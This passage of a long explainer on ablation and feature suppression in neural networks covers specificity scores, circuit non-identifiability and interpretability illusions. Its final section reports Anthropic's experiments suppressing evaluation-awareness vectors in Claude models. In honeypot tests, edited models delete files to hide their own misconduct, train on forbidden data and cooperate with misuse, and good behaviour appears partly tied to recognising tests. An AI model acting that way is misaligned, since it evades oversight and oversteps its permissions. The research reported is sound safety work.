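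A request such as "Answer, and say that you are not certain" can serve the same purpose as the visible exit. If the suppressed model complies, it can still follow instructions and write hedges, so suppression must have changed when it hedges without being asked. If it cannot comply, suppression may have removed a more basic ability.

Researchers can also compare edits that do equal general damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed a core set of parameters from language models, and the models then predicted human brain activity less well. But they also became much worse at predicting text, so general damage could partly explain the loss. The paper recommends varying how much is removed, and comparing edits that remove different parameters but harm text prediction equally. If zeroing the hedging latent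 raises perplexity by 5%, for example, a researcher can find other edits that raise it by 5% and check whether they reduce hedging as much.

### A table of features and behaviors

The most informative test suppresses several features one at a time and measures several behaviors each time. The numbers below are invented and show changes in percentage points.

| Latent set to zero | Hedging | Refusals | Bulleted lists |
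|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging latent | −50 | −3 | −2 |
| Refusal latent | −4 | −45 | 0 |
| List latent | −1 | −2 | −40 |

If each latent is specific to the behavior in its name, the large effects lie on the diagonal and the rest of the table is close to zero. A latent that supports fluency in general would produce large effects across its row.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, condenses each row into one number, the ablation specificity:

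specificity = drop in the target behavior / average size of the change in everything else

For the hedging latent, the specificity is 50 / ((3 + 2) / 2) = 20. The formula ignores the sign of the other changes, so a rise in one behavior cannot cancel a fall in another. If zeroing the latent had also cut refusals by 50 points and lists by 30, the specificity would be 50 / 40 = 1.25. Bal treats a value near 1 as indistinguishable from general damage.

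The ratio can be misleading without the row it comes from. Adding eight behaviors that the edit does not affect would raise the specificity from 20 to 100 without any change in the latent. An average can also hide one serious side effect among many small ones. A latent that lowers hedging by only 1 point could score 20 if its other effects averaged 0.05 points.

### Double dissociation

In the first two rows of the invented table, zeroing the hedging latent reduces hedging but leaves refusals mostly unchanged, and zeroing the refusal latent does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, call this pattern a double dissociation.

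One of these results alone would be weak evidence that the behaviors depend on different components. Suppose both depend on a single ability, rated from 0 to 10, and hedging needs a level of at least 6 while refusing needs only 3. An edit that lowers the level to 4 would stop the model from hedging but not from refusing. But no level would stop it from refusing while still letting it hedge, so the second result rules out this explanation.

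A double dissociation does not prove that two behaviors have separate mechanisms. Hedging and refusing could depend on the same estimate of uncertainty and differ only in the last step, where one latent promotes words like "possibly" and another promotes phrases like "I can't help". Zeroing the first latent would then reduce only hedging, and zeroing the second would reduce only refusals, even though the two behaviors share most of their mechanism.

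Two edits to a single feature can also produce a double dissociation. Suppose low values of an uncertainty feature lead to "definitely" and high values lead to "possibly". Pushing the feature down removes "possibly", and pushing it up removes "definitely". The small numbers off the diagonal don't rule out a latent's contribution to another behavior, since redundancy or self-repair could be hiding it.

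### Ten robot skills

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) filled in a complete table of this kind for a model that controls a robot. They edited the model's weights, so the experiment is closer to a knockout than to feature suppression. To remove a skill, they started with a model trained on all ten skills and subtracted a multiple of the weight change that training on that skill had produced. The edited model then attempted every skill 20 times.

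The edit failed to suppress three of the ten skills. It eliminated two others, along with nearly everything else the robot could do. Each of the other five fell to 15% success or less, while the rest of the robot's skills partly survived. Wang and colleagues retested these five from new starting positions, with an edit strength chosen for each. The last column applies Bal's formula, using the share of its success without the edit that each skill lost.

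| Skill removed | Successes | Success kept by the other nine, on average | Success rate of the worst-affected other skill | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0 (opening a drawer) | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% | 4.5 |
| Skill 2 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Skill 3 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Skill 5 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Skill 6 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% | 1.0 |

Someone who tested only the target skill would have judged all five edits perfect and missed their effects on other behaviors. A random control would not have revealed those effects. In an earlier test, a random change of the same size reduced success on the target by only 25%, which shows that the edit's direction mattered but not whether the edit affected other skills.

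### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest table of steering side effects for language models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviors in two of Google's Gemma 3 models and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and kept the 47–52 vectors per model that reliably changed the intended behavior. They steered with each vector at five strengths, and another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4.

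Between 33% and 50% of the pairs Ong and colleagues tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22–33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Obvious breakdown cannot explain these results, because the researchers had limited the strengths so that perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text did not become repetitive.

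A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. Vectors that made answers more elaborate tended to raise initiative, depth of explanation and the use of examples together, and vectors that made answers terser lowered all three. Terser answers could also explain part of the drop in hedging. But answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so correcting for it would leave most of them unexplained.

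Two behaviors could also affect each other in opposite ways. In the smallest Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. The similarity of the two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector the researcher uses. At best, similarity explained 23% of the variation.

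These numbers depend on an AI judge. A second judge agreed closely with it, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviors without seeing the scores, the ratings met the study's standard for agreement for only four of them. The table also combines amplification with suppression, so it does not show how many side effects suppression alone has.

### What successful control costs

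Most other measurements come from steering a model toward a behavior. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* The table shows results for the smaller model, all scored from 0 to 2. Relevance measures how well an answer addresses its instruction. The first method listed is the one described earlier for finding a refusal direction. A-PSR learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token.

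| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With the simplest method, the losses were nearly as large as the gain. Changing the language more than doubled that method's loss of relevance, while its gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31. Measuring side effects on one set of prompts may therefore greatly underestimate them on another. No steering method in either model produced more of the target concept than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall.

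Steering with SAE latents can harm a model's other abilities too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a Goodfire tool that automatically chooses latents to produce a requested style, such as humorous or empathetic. Two Llama models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Steering reduced accuracy from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

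When steering lowers a model's accuracy, the new behavior may explain only part of the loss. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B to reason more briefly about math problems, which shortened its reasoning by 22.8% and cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking for brief reasoning in the prompt shortened it by 29.6%, but accuracy fell only to 47.2%. Brevity alone therefore cannot explain most of the accuracy lost through steering.

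Setting latents to zero can have much milder side effects. When McKenzie and colleagues zeroed 26 latents in Llama-3.3-70B, the model restarted its answers less often, but the quality of its first attempts barely changed. This is good evidence that the edit did not reduce restarts by making the model worse at answering in general. It does not show that the latents affect only restarts, because first-attempt quality is just one of the measures that a full evaluation would include.

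### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Researchers usually name a latent after the text that activates it, but the side effects of suppressing it depend on how later layers use it. Even when a latent seems to match its label perfectly, suppressing it can change behaviors that the label doesn't suggest.

Bal demonstrated this in a small artificial network whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, the median ablation specificity was about 134. But specificity was zero for 2 of the 22 features that the network represented well, even though the matching latent's direction was almost identical to the feature's apart from sign. In both cases, two features pointed in opposite directions and shared one latent, which was active for only one of them. Zeroing the latent could not affect the other feature, but steering with it could. Bal therefore recommends reporting a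 latent's specificity together with how often it is active, because a score of zero can mean either that the latent has no effect or that it was inactive and there was nothing to remove.

Something similar may happen in real models. *Many Are My Names* describes latents associated with storytelling that bring out the model's assistant persona when researchers steer them negatively. Subtracting a feature past zero could therefore add an unrelated behavior.

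A feature's label can also give the wrong idea of what suppressing it will do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed SAE features aligned with a "truth" direction. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the removal did not make the model more accurate. The features affected the answers, but they behaved more like a bias toward answering "True" than a representation of which statements are true.

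In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents had the same effect every time. The effects varied especially widely for latents that were active when the model had to copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt.

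We would expect this from a latent that helps with copying. Removing it should lower the score for whichever word the prompt calls for, such as "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. A researcher who scored particular words would find hundreds of seemingly unrelated side effects, even though the latent may have only one function.

### Checks that miss the damage

Researchers often measure perplexity and benchmark accuracy to check that an edit has not damaged a model. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering at the Source* that both measures can miss severe damage. They strengthened and suppressed six personas, such as "evil" and "sycophantic", in a Qwen and a Llama model, and had an AI judge score the coherence of the models' text.

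MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. In the Qwen model, strengthening a persona and suppressing it raised perplexity about equally, but strengthening it reduced coherence much faster. Suppression also damaged the text when pushed too far.

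These stable MMLU scores seem to contradict the large losses that Sprejer and colleagues found on the same test. The methods and strengths differed, but the answer format probably mattered too. Sprejer and colleagues made the models write out their reasoning and marked an answer wrong if the model never stated it in the required form, so damage to the text could lower the score. A model that only has to choose a letter can do well even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

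Perplexity has a different weakness. Izawa and colleagues calculated it by giving the steered text to the unedited model, and repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict.

Asking a judge about coherence directly is better, but definitions of coherence vary. Izawa and colleagues counted an answer as coherent only if it was also free of invented facts. The judge instructions printed in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent, so a model that replaced every hedge with a confident falsehood would pass. A researcher who suppresses hedging therefore needs to measure accuracy separately, preferably in long answers as well as short ones.

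### Shared components can be part of the mechanism

A feature can help produce a behavior even if suppressing it has broad side effects. In phenylketonuria, the loss of an enzyme affects the skin as well as the brain, but it still causes the intellectual disability. Similarly, an uncertainty estimate that affects hedging, refusals and requests for clarification could be an essential step in all three.

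Hoang and colleagues found evidence of such shared components. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy the word after it. In another, it had to learn from the prompt which label went with which words. For one type of SAE, they selected five latents that were almost always active in the copying task and nine that were almost always active in the labeling task, and four latents were in both sets.

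| Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without similar random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Five copying latents | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Nine labeling latents | 18.4% | 93.6% |

Accuracy was 100% before the edits because the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly. The random latents were about as active as the selected ones, so removing active latents is not enough to explain the damage. The researchers removed each set as a whole, so the contribution of the four shared latents is uncertain. But the results are consistent with the shared latents serving a function that both tasks need, such as finding relevant information earlier in the prompt. If so, a low specificity score for "copying" would mean that the label is too narrow, not that the latents are irrelevant.

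The feature could still be a background condition, like the oxygen in Mackie's burning house, rather than a shared component. Swapping the feature's values between hedged and plain answers would help to tell which it is, because a background condition has nearly the same value in both, so the swap would change little.

High specificity doesn't prove that a latent plays a central role either. A latent that only promotes the word "possibly" would score very well on specificity, because removing it would hardly affect anything else, but it would reveal little about how the model decides that an answer is uncertain. The less specific latent, which also affects refusals and requests for clarification, might explain much more.

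## Can different mechanisms pass the same suppression test?

A suppression result supports one account of a behavior only if it counts against the others. If two accounts both predict that zeroing a latent will cut the hedging rate from 60% to 10%, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. Evidence identifies an explanation when no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow this idea from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behavior at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

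### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search thoroughly for explanations. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first searched for circuits by testing every possible subset of neurons and connections with everything else removed, and kept the subsets that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and often more than one gate fitted. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.2 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only values above 0.7 do.

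The network had 85 error-free circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. A neuron passed only if copying its value from one input to another changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms and found neurons that passed for both. In total, there were 159 different ways to fit the two algorithms to the network.

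The number of explanations grew quickly when they repeated the searches on networks with wider hidden layers.

| Search | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to place an algorithm within the network. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

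These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, partly because adding an idle connection to an error-free circuit produces another error-free circuit. In one XOR network, the formulas "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" and "NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))" both fitted, but they used the same neurons and differed only in which of a neuron's values counted as 1. A more substantial difference was that either of two neurons in that network could supply "A OR B", much as either component could in the toy OR circuit, so the best explanation may include both.

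The problem also occurs beyond logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Given "A B C D … A B C", with a random word in place of each letter, the model should answer "D". The researchers used five word sets, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, and extracted three circuits per set from each model. Their search method removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output.

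All 75 circuits passed a suppression test. When the researchers disabled the connections in a circuit, the model gave the right answer in at most 0.44% of cases. Someone who had found only one of these circuits could easily have called it the copying mechanism.

But the circuits overlapped surprisingly little. In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections when extracted with words of similar frequency, and 36.6% when the frequencies differed. Only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range.

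Most of these differences did not affect what the circuits could do. Circuits did almost exactly as well on new words from the same frequency range as on the original set. The researchers also added the connections that appeared for only one range to the core that all five sets of words shared. This improved accuracy on other ranges 81–97% as much as on the connections' own range. They conclude that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference between the rules.

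The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They did not test for differences among features inside a component, where an SAE latent would be.

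### Different circuits from different methods

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis while keeping the model and task fixed. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was the name completion described earlier, in which Mary gives something to John. The choices included the type of ablation, the score and the threshold for keeping a connection, and every setting came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

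Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behavior to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

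Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The methods therefore found something real about the model, but two reasonable analysts could still contradict each other.

The two studies agree that one discovered circuit is weak evidence of a unique mechanism, but differ on whether the different circuits do the same thing. Mahale found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

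This conflict is smaller than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, close to the rate for guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task are weak evidence about how many mechanisms can do it. Kappa was also near zero for the most accurate circuits, but these agreed on about 92% of examples. The low value therefore means only that their few mistakes rarely fell on the same examples, which could also be true of two imperfect copies of one mechanism.

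Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. But given the average accuracy of 88–96% in those models, circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79–92% of examples. On this measure, the two studies had similar results. Connections found with one set of words also helped with the others, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism and which Mahale did not test. That evidence covers one search method and mainly one simple task, so it does not show that circuits from different methods are equivalent.

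### Telling mechanisms apart from the inside

Models that behave alike can still differ in measurable ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its items. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

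They then measured how easily a linear transformation could turn one model's activations into another's. If two models use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other about as much as it resembles variants of itself. The similarity score is near 1 in that case and near 0 when the models are easy to tell apart. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, even though accuracy could not distinguish these groups.

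In real language models, Sun and Toneva create variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so the result may depend on which circuit they start with if several fit the behavior. Their method compares models but does not identify the algorithm they use.

### A direction that works although the model never used it

An edit can control a behavior through a part of the model that normally plays no role in it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, which can make an unused direction look like a genuine feature. The earlier patch from (1, 0) into (0, 0) was a simple case, because it activated an entry that was otherwise always 0.

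Suppose a model hedges when a score is above 0:

score = s + 4b

Here the researcher is studying one layer, whose activation is (a, b). The value s comes from elsewhere in the model and is 2 on prompts that call for hedging and −2 on prompts that call for a plain answer. On the same prompts, a is 1 and −1 respectively, but no later part of the model uses it. The entry b could change the score, but it is always 0. This layer therefore plays no part in the decision to hedge.

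Now the researcher tests the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) by patching a value from a plain prompt into a hedged one:

1. On the hedged prompt, the activation is (1, 0), so its value along v is 0.71.
2. On the plain prompt, the activation is (−1, 0), so its value along v is −0.71. The direction appears to track hedging perfectly.
3. To replace 0.71 with −0.71, the patch adds −1.41 × v, which is (−1, −1).
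4. The activation becomes (0, −1), and the score becomes 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2, exactly as on the plain prompt.

The difference between the prompts came from entry a, and the patch converted it into a change in b. The table compares this patch with other edits to the hedged run.

| Edit | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Patch along v | (0, −1) | −2 |
| Project out v | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
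| Patch a only | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| Patch b only | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Patch the whole activation | (−1, 0) | 2 |

Projecting out v is an ordinary suppression experiment, and it removes the model's preference for hedging. Patching in the opposite direction makes the plain prompt score 2, so v would also get perfect scores on Che and Li's tests of installation and removal. The values along v all fall within the natural range. Only the last three rows reveal the problem, because replacing everything in the layer, or either entry alone, changes nothing.

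The name-completion result mentioned earlier follows a similar pattern. Makelov and colleagues used optimization to search GPT-2 small for directions that, when patched, would make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

| Location | Direction found | Direction without its irrelevant part | Whole activation |
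|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction depended mostly on a part that cannot affect the output, while the residual-stream direction hardly did. MLPs have many irrelevant directions. This one has 3,072 internal values but adds only 768 values to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. The search even found a stronger direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones.

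*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the residual stream as less prone to the problem because everything earlier components contribute at a token has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer, as s does in the example. The conference version adds that the effect appears to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### The reply to the illusion argument

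Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a genuine feature's direction will usually have an irrelevant part. Finding such a part is therefore not enough to dismiss the direction.

Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It copies its input x into the first and third of three hidden units, leaves the second at 0, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Both sides accept (0, 0, 1) as the genuine direction, but the test would reject it. Removing the direction's irrelevant part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect.

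However, this calculation uses a direction of length 0.45, and patching normally requires length 1. Rescaling the direction weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they say it would strengthen it. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45). Changing x from 1 to 5 changes the hidden units by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, which is the full effect.

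The rescaled test doesn't support the other side either. Only one direction can affect a network with a single output, so the test also accepts (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues present as illusory. They acknowledge that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the supposedly illusory direction the genuine one. Rotation couldn't do this in the hedging example, because the information never passes through the layer.

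Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch can remove about half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

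The original paper and the reply agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues' own search on the name-completion task succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control, whatever we call it. But if patching one direction in a layer has a large effect while patching the whole layer has none, the large effect is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

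### Is there such a thing as "the" hedging feature?

Claims about SAE latents can also differ for the same language model, because the latents depend on how researchers train the SAE. Barez and colleagues reported that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start. The language model is the same in both cases, so the missing features cannot reflect a change in its mechanism.

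Dictionary size also matters, because a larger dictionary can split a broad property among several narrower latents. Suppose one laboratory trains a small SAE and finds a single hedging latent. Zeroing it reduces hedging from 60% to 10%. Another laboratory trains a larger SAE on the same model and finds one latent for doubtful dates and another for doubtful names. If half the questions concern dates and half names, zeroing either latent might reduce hedging only to 35%. The first laboratory would attribute hedging to one feature and the second would attribute it to two, although both studied the same model.

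*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls this splitting. It also describes absorption, in which a specialized latent takes over part of a more general one's role. For example, a latent for medical caution might also encode that an answer is uncertain, leaving the general hedging latent inactive on medical questions. Zeroing the general latent would then do nothing on those questions, even though the model still represents the uncertainty.

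Other training choices can also have large effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers can't calculate such figures for a language model because they don't know its true features.

A latent that appears in every SAE is less likely to be an accident of training, but its label could still be wrong. Even if a latent does not recur, intervening on it may still reliably change the model's behavior. If latents from several SAEs point in somewhat different directions but suppressing any of them reduces hedging on the same questions, the evidence supports a claim about what those directions have in common, but not a claim that one particular latent is the feature the model uses.

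Two laboratories that suppress "the hedging feature" may be editing different directions, so their results could disagree even if both experiments are sound. Geneticists rarely have this problem with knockouts, because laboratories that disable a gene such as *egfl7* are disabling the same stretch of DNA, which existed before their experiments.

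## What have developers concluded from suppressing features in safety tests?

AI developers have begun to use suppression experiments as evidence of how a model will behave after release. Their most detailed experiments concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave worse in the same situation in real use. Developers can't rule this out by counting the answers that mention a test, because a model may recognize one without saying so.

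### Suppressing the signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment with 100 honeypots. A honeypot is a scenario that gives the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. In over 80% of its answers, the unedited model wrote that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved.

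Anthropic then subtracted vectors that might represent evaluation awareness from the model's activations at every token. Ten of the 14 vectors were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario".

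Every vector made the model mention tests less often. With some vectors, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. Most of the others led to misbehavior in 1–5% of honeypots or in none. Ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of tests less and never led to misbehavior.

The results for random latents are good evidence that an arbitrary edit of this size does not cause misconduct. They are a poorer comparison for the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardize. The highest figure, 8 cases in 100, is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 4–15%, and it was the largest of 14 results, obtained at strengths the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects.

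The results also depended on the test.

| Test | Unedited answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct without the edit | Misconduct with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few answers. In the financial-crime scenarios, the model rarely mentioned a test and behaved well with or without the edit. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the model's good behavior does not depend entirely on evaluation awareness. That is reasonable, although other features might still have let the model recognize the test after the edit.

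Even with the most harmful vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often on the honeypots than its unedited predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them. Suppression raised misconduct more in an earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in other ways.

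### Did the model lose its awareness or its judgment?

In one honeypot, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct. It also learns that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unedited model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

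This could mean that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the edited model did not reason about the deletion at all, whereas an unedited model that misbehaves in these scenarios usually does reason about its action. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or made it worse at reasoning.

In another scenario, researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" latent, and the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". It had not overlooked the rule, because it wrote that using the data violated the data policy. The model may have done this because its good conduct depended on recognizing tests and it no longer recognized this one, or because suppressing the latent directly weakened its restraint.

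Anthropic can't rule out that its vectors mix evaluation awareness with ethics, but thinks this less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behavior and the latents' labels do not suggest ethics. The second reason is weak because a latent's label is a poor guide to what suppressing it will do. A latent for suspicious content, for example, could help a model spot fraud and harmful requests as well as tests. Suppressing it would then make the model easier to misuse even outside tests.

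The form of the misconduct fits this explanation. In longer simulated conversations, the edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. If it had been hiding harmful goals from its testers, we might expect it to start pursuing them, but it did not. The comparison with random latents can't distinguish lost awareness from lost suspicion, because few of those latents are likely to affect either.

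Anthropic also checked whether the latents' ordinary activity predicted behavior. It ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each honeypot, without edits. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four latents distinguished good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance. Activity on the prompt alone, which the answer could not have influenced, was an even weaker predictor. These latents therefore account for little of the natural variation in conduct, even though suppressing some of them has a clear effect.

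The experiment supports the claim that some of these directions causally affect misconduct in some honeypots. Anthropic goes a little further and describes the model's good conduct as "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It adds that it does not understand the mechanism and that this need not involve strategic deception, since recognizing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

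### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and added tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. The blogger thezvi quotes the main result in *Claude Opus 4.6*: cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts rose modestly, with limited effects on other tests. Those limited effects are evidence against severe general damage to the model, which would probably have lowered the biology scores too.

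Anthropic gives two readings of the result. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, assessing whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the same protection would apply in real use. If the first reading is right, the unedited model should help with misuse more often when a request shows no sign of being a test, whereas if the second is right, it should refuse about as often with or without such signs. thezvi remarks that this should not be very hard to check.

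The edit may also have left some of the model's awareness of tests intact. thezvi reports that the edit reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness in some conditions. If the edited model still recognized many of the tests, its misconduct rate could be lower than that of a model that did not recognize them.

Results for later models vary. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern as in Opus 4.6, in which suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppression raised deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 that the effects of evaluation awareness on behavior had so far been only modest.

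In its discussion of model internals, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relies on reading activations instead of suppressing them. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a description in English. They applied it mainly to transcripts that their monitoring of an early snapshot had flagged as concerning. In one transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the autoencoder described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

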